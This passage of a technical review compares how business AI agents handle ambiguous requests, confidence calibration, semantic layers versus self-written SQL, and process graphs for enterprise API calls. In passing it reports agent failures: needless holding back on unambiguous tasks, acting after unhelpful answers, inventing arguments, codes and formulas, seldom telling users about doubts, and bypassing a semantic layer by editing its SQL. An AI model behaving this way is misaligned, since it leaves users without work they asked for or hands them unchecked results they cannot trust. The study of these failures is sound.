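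With the two methods that let the agent hold back, it never acted on the wrong record, but the share of tasks completed fell from about 74% to 32% with one method and 26% with the other. The paper reports zero unnecessary questions because it counts a question as unnecessary only when the task has a single plausible record. The better method held back in 68% of runs, and in 60% of all runs it held back even though the task had one correct answer.

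Under the threshold rule, this much caution could still be justified. Acting directly produced a wrong action in 26% of runs, while the better method produced a question or a pause in 68%. If users could answer every question, the better method would be preferable whenever a wrong action was more than about 2.6 times as bad as a question. That seems likely for emails sent to the wrong person or meetings cancelled by mistake. However, the experiment ended when the agent asked, so it does not show how often the answers would have led to the right action.

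### Questions that agents plan and then drop

Database questions are often ambiguous in several ways. *Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested 171 vague questions, with an average of 3.6 points per question that only the user could settle. Claude Opus 4.8 played both the agent and the simulated user. The agent got 22.8% of the questions right when it had to answer immediately, and 74.3% when it could inspect the database and ask for clarification.

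Even then, it raised only 2.6 of the 3.6 points on average. More than half of its correct answers depended on at least one lucky guess. The researchers kept only questions that the model could solve once it had every clarification, so the results isolate its handling of ambiguity and probably overstate its accuracy on ordinary questions.

Requiring the agent to ask more questions improved its accuracy, but with diminishing returns. Accuracy rose from 64.9% with two required questions to 88.9% with ten. At ten, only about half of the questions concerned points that mattered. The rest were about minor details or things the user couldn't answer.

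When Li and colleagues told the agent to list its questions in advance, it planned an average of 4.1 but asked 3.3. It often went straight to writing the query after a few answers. They moved the list into separate software, which accepted a query only after the agent had asked or deliberately dropped every question. This raised the agent's coverage of open points from 80.8% to 87.5%, and its accuracy from 79.5% to 81.3%. On a second set of 225 questions, coverage also rose, but accuracy fell slightly, from 69.8% to 67.1%.

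The agent asked fewer questions and was less accurate when its prompt contained the whole database description from the start. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports a similar pattern in question answering. Models could recognise an ambiguous question when researchers asked them to judge it, but they seldom raised the ambiguity themselves, and adding retrieved text made them even less likely to do so. A lookup may therefore discourage an agent from asking a question it still needs to ask.

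### Testing the rule's assumptions

The threshold rule needs a trustworthy value for *p*. A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that, for example, cases reported at 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Expected calibration error, a common measure of miscalibration, groups cases by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success rate across the groups, so a perfect score is 0.

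Agents usually do badly on this measure. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), GPT-5.1 was overconfident in every setting, with errors from 0.24 to 0.66. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports agents that predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Neither study tested in-house names. Wu and Xiao's results on redefined words suggest that such names are no easier, since stated confidence there was slightly worse than chance at identifying wrong answers.

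Overconfidence has a large effect on the rule. Suppose an agent reports 85% confidence but is right only 45% of the time, and that a wrong reading carries a penalty of 5 and a question a penalty of 1. The agent would act without asking because it expects a penalty of 0.75, but the true expected penalty is 2.75.

A more accurate model does not necessarily fix this. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models, and the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Training can help, though. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method of rewarding an agent when its confidence matches the eventual outcome of a task, which cut calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 on simulated household tasks.

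Software built only to match records does better still. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues, 2025) reports errors between 0.004 and 0.055 for a small model trained to decide whether two entries describe the same thing. That is probably good enough for the 0.8 threshold, but not for the payment, where a threshold of 0.998 leaves room for an error of only 0.002. Confirming such a low failure rate would also take about 1,500 correct resolutions in a row. For payments, requiring confirmation every time, or an identifier such as an invoice number, is more practical than relying on a confidence score.

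A single score also mixes doubt caused by a difficult task with doubt caused by an unclear request, and only the second is a reason to ask the user. Matsnev had agents report the two separately and ask whenever their doubt about the request reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tests used shopping and household tasks, half of them with a detail removed. On the household tasks, separate scores did 73% better than a single score on a measure that combines how many unclear requests the agents caught with how many of their questions were justified.

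The right cut-off varied between models. On the household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 48% of the unclear requests at a cut-off of 0.5 and only 4% at 0.75. DeepSeek-v3.2 did so on more than 90% at either setting. A company that changes models would therefore need to set the cut-off again. Average success across all the tests also fell from 28.6% to 27.0%, apparently because the extra reporting took effort away from the task.

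The rule's other main assumption is that the user knows the answer. In the tau-bench experiment, two thirds of the original tasks gave the simulated customer only a name and a postcode, which both accounts shared. The two newest models made 14 changes after questioning whether they had the right account. In ten of these cases, the customer's answer could not distinguish the accounts, and the model went ahead anyway. None of the 14 changes followed an answer that could.

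Users can also be wrong. When Zhao and colleagues added the sentence "There is only one" to a request, and the search showed a count of two, the rate at which 18 earlier agents acted rose from 65% to 78%. The agents would have done better to check the claim, because the count contradicted it.

If only half of answers settle the matter, asking is half as useful, and the threshold for the wrong read falls from 0.8 to 0.6. A useless answer doesn't justify making a payment, so the agent also needs the option of stopping. If leaving an invoice unpaid for a day costs 20, stopping is better than paying whenever *p* is below 0.96.

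### Sensible defaults or more questions

The case for defaults is that people dislike answering questions, and agents ask many poor ones. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested agents with a simulated user who answered only from a fixed list of preferences. On ambiguous database questions, GPT-5.4 made an average of 0.89 wrong assumptions per conversation without guidance. When told to ask about anything ambiguous, it made 0.34, but conversations grew from 1.8 turns to 3.3 and it repeated itself about once per conversation. The share of conversations with no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions fell from 36% to 17%.

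A more detailed prompt, based on the mistakes in 600 earlier conversations, raised that share to 45%. Those conversations came from the same benchmarks as the test, so the prompt may work less well elsewhere. Even so, much of the annoyance seems to come from badly chosen questions, and a better prompt can reduce the number of those.

Defaults also let an agent continue when nobody answers its question. OpenAI's data agent asks first, then uses a default, such as a date range of the last seven or 30 days, if it gets no reply.

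Agents have reason to ask, because a default can be wrong without anyone noticing. In its guidelines for model behaviour, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it. It advises models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask where appropriate. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic's coding agent already pauses to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. However, *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites an earlier test of tool use in which agents tended to make up missing arguments instead of asking for them.

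A default is easiest to justify when the agent states it and the user can undo the result. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 13 earlier agents by making the action reversible. The agents that had held back acted more often. But of the 12 that acted when the search showed a count of two, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those cases. Having the surrounding software print the product, dates and recipients with every result would be safer than relying on the model to mention them.

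Who chose the default also matters. If the finance team has decided and recorded that "last quarter" always means the fiscal quarter, the agent doesn't need to ask each time. A fixed default can't settle which Falcon a person means, because the answer depends on who is asking, so a model that picks one anyway is guessing, even if it is usually right.

### Rewriting in-house acronyms

Some terms have only one meaning in the organisation, and the difficulty is getting the agent to look them up. Salesforce's *9 Steps to Mitigate Agent Misunderstandings* describes a consulting firm whose agent gave wrong answers to questions such as "Who's the KSDM for opportunity ABC?" KSDM stands for Key Sales Domain Manager, and an opportunity is a possible sale. The model could not connect the acronym with the right field in the firm's customer database, and the firm did not want to reorganise the database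 for the agent.

Salesforce added a step that rewrites each question before the agent does anything else. The step uses a prompt containing the firm's vocabulary to make the request more explicit in no more than 50 words. For example, it rewrites "Who is the KSDM for ACME?" as an instruction to find the Key Sales Domain Manager for ACME in the table of roles, keeping only the entry with `Primary__c = true`. The agent then writes its database query from the new wording.

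The same prompt covers ordinary words with special meanings. In sales, "pipeline" usually means deals that are still open, but at this firm it covers all seven stages of a deal, including the two that also count as "won". Nothing about the word would prompt a model to look it up, so the model would probably leave out those two stages and report a total that was too low.

The agent's instructions therefore require the rewriting step for every request, even when no term looks unfamiliar. This avoids errors in spotting terms, which later steps can rarely catch. It also adds a model call to every request, including those that need no rewriting.

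Salesforce recommends testing the prompt on real questions and recording success rates after each release, but it publishes no rates for this firm. It calls the method a stop-gap and says built-in tools for the same purpose were in development or customer trials in May 2025. The mappings also need upkeep. The published example uses three different names for the field that marks a KSDM. Salesforce may have changed the names for publication, but in a live system at least two of them would probably make the query fail.

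Rewriting is riskier for a term with two meanings, because it removes the evidence that there was a choice, whereas a failed query is at least visible. A fixed rule for rewriting "Falcon" would mislead the account team, just as a global memory would. For such terms, the rewriting step should pass on both possible meanings along with the user's original words.

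## Defined metrics against freely written queries

Once an agent knows which kind of churn the employee means, it still has to get the figure. It can write the database query itself from table and column names, or pick a defined metric and let a semantic layer generate the query by fixed rules. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the second method as a better-posed task. The model matches the request to an approved list of metrics and dimensions instead of translating free text into SQL, the standard language for database queries.

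### Churn computed both ways

A semantic layer needs an exact rule for each count in a metric. For subscription churn, the full definition might be:

```
metric: subscription_churn
formula: cancelled_in_period / active_at_start
cancelled_in_period: cancelled_on between start_date and end_date
active_at_start: started_on before start_date,
                 and not cancelled before start_date
default_filter: is_test = false
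```

The agent supplies the metric's name, the product number and the two dates, as in the earlier `query_metric` call, and the layer writes the query. Suppose 5,000 Falcon subscriptions were active on 1 August and customers cancelled 210 over the next three months. The result is 210 / 5,000, or 4.2%.

An agent without the definition might write this query instead:

```
SELECT 1.0 * SUM(CASE WHEN cancelled_on
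                 BETWEEN '2026-08-01' AND '2026-10-31'
                 THEN 1 ELSE 0 END) / COUNT(*)
FROM subscriptions
WHERE product_id = 'PRD-0417';
```

The query runs and uses the right product and dates, but it divides by every Falcon subscription in the table, including 2,000 that ended before August, 900 that began later and 100 that engineers created for testing. It also counts 30 test subscriptions as cancellations. The result is 240 / 8,000, or 3.0%, which looks plausible.

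Models make the same kind of mistake in published tests. In an example from *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026), a manager at a group of car dealers asks for last month's service revenue. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a query that ran but left out four conditions in the approved definition, including the restrictions to closed repair orders and retail customers.

The error can also be too small to notice by looking at the answer. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (Ye, 2026) describes a question about the average fee for a €50 credit transaction. In the company's fee table, an empty cell means that a rule applies to every value. Agents that took it to mean "unknown" dropped those rules and answered 0.353053 instead of 0.352294, a difference of about 0.2%.

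### Errors that show and errors that don't

A semantic layer, by contrast, returns an error when a request falls outside its definitions. If the employee asks for churn by payment method, and payment method is not one of the metric's dimensions, the agent can then tell her that it has no approved way to compute the figure.

An agent that writes its own queries would look for a column with a suitable name and probably return something. dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* (2026) notes that a model writing SQL has no built-in way to recognise that some joins are problematic, so it attempts every question. This is sometimes useful, because the answer may well be right. But the employee cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, whereas if she got an error message, she would at least go to an analyst.

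### dbt Labs' benchmark

dbt Labs sells a semantic layer, and its staff have published the best-known comparison of the two methods. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, used 11 questions about insurance claims, policies and premiums, and ran each one 20 times. When a model wrote its own queries, its prompt contained the description of the whole database. Ganz and Perigaud note that this would be impractical for a larger database, so written queries may do worse in practice.

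| Questions | Sonnet 4.6, written queries | Sonnet 4.6, semantic layer | GPT-5.3 Codex, written queries | GPT-5.3 Codex, semantic layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tables: 8 that the layer covers | 62.5% | 100% | 51.2% | 100% |
| Original tables: 3 that it cannot express | 70.0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Original tables: all 11 | 64.5% | 72.7% | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| Three tables added: all 11 | 90.0% | 98.2% | 84.1% | 100% |

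On the original tables, the layer scored about eight points higher overall than written queries, but the differences were much larger between the questions it covered and those it didn't. It was always right on the eight questions it covered, while written queries were right only 51% to 63% of the time. It always failed on the other three because answering them meant following links through more tables than the layer allows. GPT-5.3 Codex got those three right in every run by writing SQL.

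Written queries have improved a great deal. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 32.7% with them on the same questions, about half of what the newer models scored. The layer's score rose more slowly over the same period, from 60.5% to 72.7%, and can't go higher without changes to the tables.

Ganz and Perigaud then asked a language model to add as few tables as possible so that the layer could answer all 11 questions. It created three tables that combine existing ones, along with the definitions the layer needed. With the new tables, Sonnet's score for written queries rose by 25.5 points, and switching to the layer added another 8.2. For GPT-5.3 Codex, the two gains were 19.6 and 15.9 points. The new tables therefore helped more than the layer did, at least for a model that would otherwise write its own SQL.

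These scores probably overstate how well both methods work, since the new tables were designed around the test questions. The 20 runs show how consistent each model is, but they repeat the same questions. Each of the 11 questions is worth about nine points, so Sonnet's final gap between the two methods is less than one question.

### What the layer guarantees

Ganz and Perigaud write that the semantic layer "never silently returns wrong data", but earlier in the same article they say the model has to pick the right metric and dimensions for this to hold. The guarantee covers the query the layer generates, not the model's choice of what to ask for.

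In the Falcon request, an agent that picks `revenue_churn` would get a correctly computed share of lost income, but the managers would read it as the share of lost subscriptions. An agent that enters the calendar quarter's dates would also get a correctly computed figure that the managers would misread. If the definition is wrong, every agent that uses it will return the same wrong figure, and that consistency won't make the mistake easier to see.

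dbt's own results include a warning. In a preliminary comparison, most models scored 95% or more on the questions that the layer covers, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 87% at all four reasoning settings. According to dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark*, this comparison used five runs per question, so each figure rests on about 40 answers. Five misses in 40 is what one would expect if Opus failed the same question every time, which would suggest a consistent misreading and not an occasional slip. Ganz and Perigaud do not say whether Opus returned wrong figures or error messages. The result therefore shows that a layer does not ensure right answers, but leaves open whether the failures were silent.

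In *AgentOnto*, Pan, Zuo and colleagues (2026) measured silent errors directly. In their system, a model drafts a plan that refers to entries in an ontology, which here holds metric definitions, business entities and their links to database tables. Software checks the plan against the ontology and compiles it into a query. The 606 test requests are about development statistics and air quality. About a quarter of them should not produce a figure, because the request is unclear or the data cannot support it.

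Another version put the same ontology in the prompt and let the model write the query. Averaged over the two subjects, 50.9% of the results it returned were wrong. With checking and compilation, the rate was 5.5%, and the share of requests handled correctly rose from 51.4% to 95.9%.

That is a large improvement, but the published rates imply that the compiled version still handled 24 requests wrongly and returned a result each time. A system can therefore generate all its queries by fixed rules and still give wrong answers without warning.

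The results also depend on the ontology, which was fixed in the test that produced those figures. When the system had to build its own ontology from a database, documents and examples, it handled 87.5% of requests correctly. At a manufacturer that uses the system, it failed four of 24 test tasks because the ontology had no rule for calculating total share across price segments. It passed all 24 after someone added the rule.

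Pillai's experiment separates what software can enforce from what it must leave to the model. The model writes the SQL, and software checks it against the approved definitions and returns it for correction if it breaks a rule. On 40 deliberately difficult questions, all four models included the required filters every time. However, when Claude Opus 4.8 was asked about year-over-year change, which had no approved metric, it invented a formula in all three runs. A semantic layer would have blocked that formula, but it could not have stopped the model from using the closest existing metric instead.

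### Definitions as plain text

A company can also write its definitions down as ordinary text and let the model apply them. Cube, another seller of semantic layers, tested this approach instead of its own product. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, gave three models 100 questions about a retailer's database, of which they could score 99. Each model answered once with only the database description and once with a short text of definitions as well. (The paper gives its size as 4 KB, but it has 8,969 characters.)

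| Model | Database description only | With definitions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 17.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 23.2 |

The differences between models were not statistically significant, with or without the text. The text mainly helped with facts that aren't clear from the column names. For example, the inventory table has a row for each product, shop and day, so models that added up all the days reported about a thousand times the real stock. The data also ends in 2009, so a model that counted "last quarter" back from today found nothing.

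Almost a third of the answers were still wrong. Many of these were to questions that needed calculations the text did not define, such as percentiles, and Rumiantsau and Fokeev expect more definitions to fix them. They tested neither this nor whether compiling the definitions would work better than pasting them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded all the answers, including its own, although any bias would probably affect both conditions about equally.

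In Snowflake's experiment on the links between tables, described earlier, the text also stated how many rows on one side of a link can match a row on the other. This prevents the common mistake of counting the same amount more than once. Suppose a customer pays €12,000 a year and has three open support cases. A query that joins contracts to cases before adding up the income will count the €12,000 three times and report €36,000. The test's questions were of this type. One asked for the open support cases and the yearly income at risk for each account.

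Besides the gains in accuracy and tool calls, Snowflake reports that answers arrived about 20% sooner. It compared the text with what it calls a best-practices baseline, so the gains did not come from improving a careless set-up. But Snowflake does not name the model or make clear whether the 20% gain in accuracy means 20 percentage points or a fifth of the original score.

Tests from 2023 had already found gains from supplying business knowledge. In *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023) had GPT-4 answer 43 insurance questions, including the 11 that dbt later used. It got 16.7% right by writing SQL and 54.2% by querying a knowledge graph of the same data. All three worked at data.world, whose software ran the graph queries. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (2023) introduced BIRD, a much larger test, and compared models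 with and without a short piece of background knowledge for each question. According to Rumiantsau and Fokeev, GPT-4's score rose from 34.9% to 54.9% with that knowledge.

### Whether compiling adds anything

AgentOnto did far better when software compiled the definitions than when a model read them. Two tests on a different benchmark had weaker results. One showed an advantage that nearly disappeared with the strongest model, and the other showed no advantage.

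Both used DABStep, a public set of questions about payment fees that comes with a long manual explaining the rules. Ye turned the manual into a set of definitions and gave them to agents through a lookup tool. For comparison, Ye also compiled the definitions into database views, which are stored queries that return a ready-made table. The views correctly answered all 176 questions they covered, but those questions were only 53% of the hard ones. The rest concerned other subjects or needed further reasoning, such as working out what a merchant would have paid under different rules.

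On the 176 covered questions, agents that looked up the definitions and wrote their own SQL were less accurate than the views, by an amount that depended on the model. The weakest model, GLM-5.3 Flash, answered 60.8% correctly, and the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 94.9% correctly. Compiling the metrics would therefore have gained the strongest model only about five points. Ye concludes that companies should write the definitions first and compile only the metrics that agents are shown to get wrong.

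How the definitions reached the model mattered more. On all the hard questions, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 22.9% with no documentation, 23.8% with the whole manual in its prompt and 68.4% when it could look up one rule at a time. Part of this gain may come from the definitions, which settled a few points that the manual leaves open. Rumiantsau and Fokeev, however, mention an internal experiment in which an agent that searched for definitions did no better than one with only the database description. Their text was less than half as long as the DABStep manual, so a model may have been less likely to overlook a rule in it.

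MotherDuck, which sells an SQL database, found that agents did slightly worse with a semantic layer than with text and SQL examples. In its *AI Writes the Semantic Layer*, agents using text and examples got every question right, while those using a layer written in Malloy, a specialised query language, got 95% right and used about 2.5 times as many tokens (the units of text by which providers charge). MotherDuck's *Do AI Agents Need a Semantic Layer?* (2026) reports that agents in early runs bypassed the layer about 40% of the time by having it generate SQL and then editing the SQL themselves. The testers later forbade this. Models are trained on far more SQL than Malloy, so a layer with a simpler interface might have done better.

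The perfect score needs some caution too. MotherDuck prepared both versions from the manual and 26 worked examples, then tested them on about 400 other questions. But Ye found that DABStep's 450 questions follow only 113 patterns, and that 27 of these account for three quarters of the questions. The worked examples may therefore have covered the patterns behind most of the test questions.

Differences between the tests could explain the disagreement. In AgentOnto, a quarter of the requests called for a question or a refusal, and the version without compilation wrote its query directly from the prompt. Ye's 176 questions all had an answer, and the agents could look up rules and try out queries before they replied. A compiled layer probably helps most when users ask for things the data can't provide, and less when a strong model has good definitions and time to check its work.

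Accuracy aside, MotherDuck still recommends a layer for managing change, because a company can revise a metric once and every report that uses it will update. When the definition is written as text, each agent applies the new rule itself, and some may apply it differently.

### How far to trust these results

Most of the testers sell the kind of product they tested, and where their results disagree, each tends to favour the tester's own product. dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer, found that the layer did better, while MotherDuck, which sells an SQL database and a store for text definitions, found that those did better. Some of the people behind AgentOnto work at Omaha AIGC, a company in Shanghai, and the system is already in commercial use.

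These testers agree that models do much better when someone has written down what the data means. Ye, an independent researcher, found the same, and DABStep's operators confirmed part of that result by grading one model's answers against their unpublished key. On the hard questions, the model scored 51.9% with lookups and 18.8% with the manual in its prompt. The benefit of definitions is therefore much better established than the benefit of compiling them.

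People may not have to write the definitions by hand. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) reports 220 correct answers out of 220 on dbt's questions, using the original tables. Bodo.ai's software first collects statistics on every column, and a language model turns these into descriptions. For each question, a model then writes several candidate queries in PyDough, a language that leaves the joins to fixed rules. The system runs the candidates and compares their results. If the results differ, a model chooses between them.

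This result equals dbt's best score, which was 100% with GPT-5.3 Codex. The article leaves out that score and gives dbt's best as 98.2%. The questions had been public since 2023, so the developers could have adjusted their software to them. The contrast with hand modelling is also weaker than it looks, since a language model wrote dbt's three extra tables. Because software compiles PyDough into SQL, the result supports generating queries by fixed rules, but it challenges the need for people to model the data by hand first.

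Some preparation can be automated. *SEED* (2025) argues that much of the background knowledge in BIRD can be worked out from the database's own structure, description files and sample values. That would include which columns link two tables, or that a field contains "Yes" and "No", but not whether churn counts customers whose payment card expired, because that decision exists only where people have recorded it. Machine-written definitions can also make results worse, as Anthropic found with its own agent.

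### Using both methods

dbt Labs and MotherDuck both suggest trying defined metrics first and falling back on written queries. dbt's figures show how much this could help. On the original tables, an agent that used the layer for the eight questions it covers and wrote SQL for the other three would have scored about 92% with Sonnet and 100% with GPT-5.3 Codex, without any new tables. This assumes that the agent always knows when to switch, which should be easy if the layer returns an error, but not if a similar metric happens to exist.

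Some systems use both methods to answer a single question. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) describes one such agent, QUVI. By February 2026 it led Spider 2.0, a benchmark built on large, realistic company databases, with 94.15% on one of its three parts. QUVI's semantic layer can only join tables that are directly linked, so it cannot express every query. The agent therefore requests several partial queries from the layer, reads the SQL it returns, and writes the final query itself. The column names and formulas come from approved definitions, but the agent could still combine the parts wrongly, so the layer no longer guarantees the result.

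Falling back to written queries also brings back silent errors. Sonnet's written queries were wrong 30% of the time on the three questions that dbt's layer could not express, and a wrong query would give the user the same kind of number as a right one. The surrounding software can label each answer with the method that produced it. Snowflake gives the example of a churn figure shown with the version of its definition, so the user can see that it differs from last week's partly because the definition changed. The Falcon email could likewise name the metric and its version, or state that the agent wrote the query for this request and that nobody has reviewed it.

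## Graphs and code lists for multi-step calls

An agent can calculate a churn figure with one query, and a mistake leaves the database unchanged. Other office tasks require it to create several records in a row, with later records referring to earlier ones. To buy goods, for example, an agent must create a purchase order, record the delivery against it and then enter the supplier's invoice. Even if it finds the right interface for every step, it may make the calls in the wrong order, fill in a field that doesn't exist, or enter a code that a field doesn't accept.

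Khan and Farea, whose purchase-order agent appeared earlier, tried to prevent all three mistakes with a knowledge graph that combines two public standards. Under OData, a standard for business web services, each service publishes a description of its records and fields, but not the order in which a business uses them. BPMN is a notation for flow charts of business processes. These charts show the order of the tasks but not the data each task needs.

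### From a request to two valid calls

The graph has nodes for 132 collections of records from 42 services. A collection, such as `PurchaseOrder`, holds one kind of record that programs can read or add to. Other nodes stand for 51 tasks in 14 business processes, and "next" links put the tasks in order. Software loaded the collections from the published service descriptions. Khan and Farea wrote the process layer by hand, as well as 45 links between tasks and the collections they use. Each list of accepted codes has its own node, so the system can look it up exactly instead of using a similarity search.

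In simplified form, the part of the graph for purchasing looks like this:

```
(Create purchase order) --uses-->    (PurchaseOrder)
(Create purchase order) --next-->    (Post goods receipt)
(Post goods receipt)    --uses-->    (MaterialDocumentHeader)
(PurchaseOrderType)     --accepts--> [NB, UB, FO]
```

Suppose a user asks for a purchase order to supplier 4711 with a valid type code, followed by the goods receipt that records the delivery.

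1. Vector search compares the request with a short summary of each collection and finds `PurchaseOrder`.
2. A graph query goes from `PurchaseOrder` to the task that uses it, follows the "next" link to "Post goods receipt", and arrives at `MaterialDocumentHeader`, which vector search could easily miss.
3. The search tool returns the required fields, the accepted codes and the order of the two tasks. It also indicates that one order can contain many items, so the agent has to send the items as a list.
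4. The agent creates the purchase order, and the server returns its number, 4500001234.
5. The agent creates the goods receipt with that number as its reference.

The two calls are:

```
POST PurchaseOrder {
  "Supplier": "4711",
  "PurchaseOrderType": "NB",
  "PurchaseOrderItem": [{"Material": "M-001", "Quantity": 5}]
}

POST MaterialDocumentHeader {
  "ReferenceDocument": "4500001234",
  "DocumentType": "WE"
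}
```

A call can pass a check of field names and codes and still be wrong. The code UB is also on the list, but it would create an order to move stock instead of buying it. The example request mentions no material or quantity, yet the order is for five units of M-001. The example may leave out part of the request, but if the agent made these values up, the check would not have caught it.

### What the links add to search

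Khan and Farea tested 74 requests that state a business goal and share few words with the later steps. They measured recall in the top three, the share of the correct collections that appear among the first three results. Recall rose from 0.675 with vector search alone to 0.732 with the graph.

This gain is uncertain. Its p-value was 0.037, which is not significant after the usual correction for multiple tests, because the researchers ran two tests on these requests and the threshold drops to 0.025. With a smaller embedding model, the gain was less than one point. The test was also biased towards the graph, because the hand-written links determined which answers counted as correct. In an earlier version with 20 such requests, the gain was 15 points. Many of the newer requests name the business process, which makes them easier for vector search, so the benefit probably depends on how people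 phrase their requests.

Removing either the hand-written links or the "next" links from the graph lowered recall to the level of vector search. On the other 64 requests, using the graph lowered recall from 0.917 to 0.901, because the added collections sometimes pushed a correct result out of the top three. Khan and Farea also tried 110 requests on services that had no process descriptions, where the graph did no better than simple word matching. They had predicted this, because they attribute the benefit to the order of tasks rather than to graph structure in general.

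An earlier system had much larger gains. *Graph RAG-Tool Fusion* (Lumer, Basavaraju and colleagues, 2025) linked tools directly to each other. For example, a tool that fetches a share price needs a ticker symbol from another tool. On 573 fictional tools, a score from 0 to 1 for ranking the right tools near the top rose from 0.210 to 0.856. On 33 tools from another team's benchmark, it rose only from 0.440 to 0.521, and the share of right tools in the top ten fell from 0.663 to 0.598. The fictional tools had about four times as many dependencies each, and these dependencies made up most of the correct answers, which favours a system that links tools this way.

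### How many tasks the agents finished

Khan and Farea then had agents carry out 81 multi-step requests, three times each, on a simulated server. Their agent completed 38.7% of runs. A baseline agent, whose search returned only the names of services, collections and fields, completed 10.3%.

Much of the difference arose because the baseline made no attempt to read or create a record in 173 of its 243 runs, compared with 78 for the agent with the graph. The agents also differed in how they searched and how much detail they received, so the result does not show how much the process links contributed. In runs where the search had found every collection needed, the rates were 48.9% with the graph and 17.5% for the baseline, which suggests that the extra detail helped independently of the search.

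Another limit was the language model, which had about 30 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card. In a side test of 26 requests, the researchers gave both agents the correct specifications, so neither depended on search. The graph agent still completed only 25.6% of runs and the baseline 35.9%.

A stronger model should do better, but real systems are also more demanding. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and three other models on 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a widely used open-source business system. The agents met every hard requirement in 25.9% of trials. When they did, their plans were close to the best possible, so most failures came from breaking stated rules rather than choosing poor trade-offs. The agents had to find some of these rules in notes on supplier and product records.

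That average includes agents that clicked through screens, which did worse than agents that could write code. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, solved 60.7% of the tasks at least once in five tries when it could write code, and 38.3% when it worked from screenshots. Rana and Ivanov did not give any agent a process graph, so their results show only that larger models also break business rules.

### What depends on 45 links

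The graph expands from whatever the first search finds, so a wrong first result brings in a chain of wrong steps. Suppose the agent rewords a request about a purchase order and the search returns `SalesOrder`. The graph would then add the later steps of selling, such as invoicing the customer. Because these steps fit together, the agent would have little reason to doubt them. Expansion can also lead to records that the person asking isn't allowed to read, which is a problem for access controls to handle.

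Khan and Farea think such wrong starts explain why their agent did worse than the baseline on an earlier set of 26 requests, completing 19.2% of runs against 29.5%, though that difference could be due to chance. They had the model confirm each starting point before the graph expanded it, which removed all three of the agent's invalid attempts to create records. This check could reject a wrong collection but not add one the search had missed, and completion rose only to 20.5%. The agent finished 42% of the runs in which the search found everything the agent needed, and none of the others.

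The links are fairly quick to write. One of the researchers rewrote the links for ten tasks under a timer, taking about 20 minutes per task, and every link matched the original. At that rate, all 41 linked tasks would take about 14 hours. However, that researcher already knew the services, and a large company may have hundreds of processes.

A language model can do much of the first draft. Given the tasks and the list of collections, it proposed 53 links, of which 42 were correct, a precision of 0.79. The original mapping had 45 links, so recall was 0.93. A reviewer could easily reject most of the 11 wrong proposals. The three missing links are more of a problem, because a reviewer who only checks proposals will not see them.

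*ParaAgent* (2026) describes machine-made links on a much larger scale, between some 50,000 tools. Three models voted on possible links, and a fourth broke ties. The system kept 147,503 links and marked 43,087 of them as hard, meaning that one tool requires the other's output. The rest record an order that is common but not required. Khan and Farea's "next" links don't distinguish between the two, and their import also drops the branching points in the flow charts. If a process required a manager's approval only for large orders, their graph would keep the approval step but lose the condition.

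Another option is to derive links from past work. *Dynamic Tool Dependency Retrieval for Lightweight Function Calling* (2025) describes how to compute them from example plans, based on which tools followed which. Nobody has to write these links by hand, but they record what people usually did, which may differ from what the rules require.

### Lists fix codes but not field names

In a separate experiment, Khan and Farea wrote 56 requests that each implied a code without naming it. "A standard purchase order", for example, implies NB. They ran each request three times with each of three kinds of context, for 168 runs per kind. The table covers only the runs in which the agent tried to create a record.

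| Context for the agent | Runs that attempted a write | Runs with an invalid call | Invented codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of services, collections and fields | 127 | 100 (79%) | 60 |
| The same, with code lists pasted as text | 128 | 59 (46%) | 0 |
| Full typed context from the graph | 101 | 3 (3%) | 0 |

Some invented codes were near misses, such as "EX WORKS" instead of EXW for delivery terms. The most common, with 19 of the 60 cases, was NB, a real code for a standard purchase order that the agent used as a sales order type. The model had probably learned from public text that NB means a standard order, but not which field it belongs to. A glossary entry reading "NB: standard order" could lead to the same mistake, and checking that the code exists somewhere in the system would not catch it. A useful code list therefore has to be specific to one field.

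Pasting in the code lists stopped the agent from inventing codes, but it still used field names that don't exist, so nearly half of the runs still contained an invalid call. With the full typed context, three errors remained, and in two of them the agent put a field from the order's header on one of the order's items.

The full context also made the agent less likely to act. In 45 of the 168 runs with full context, it only replied in text. If text-only runs count as failures, the share of all runs in which the agent attempted a write and made no invalid calls is 16% with names only, 41% with pasted lists and 58% with the full context. The order is the same as in the table, but the gap between pasted lists and the full context is much smaller.

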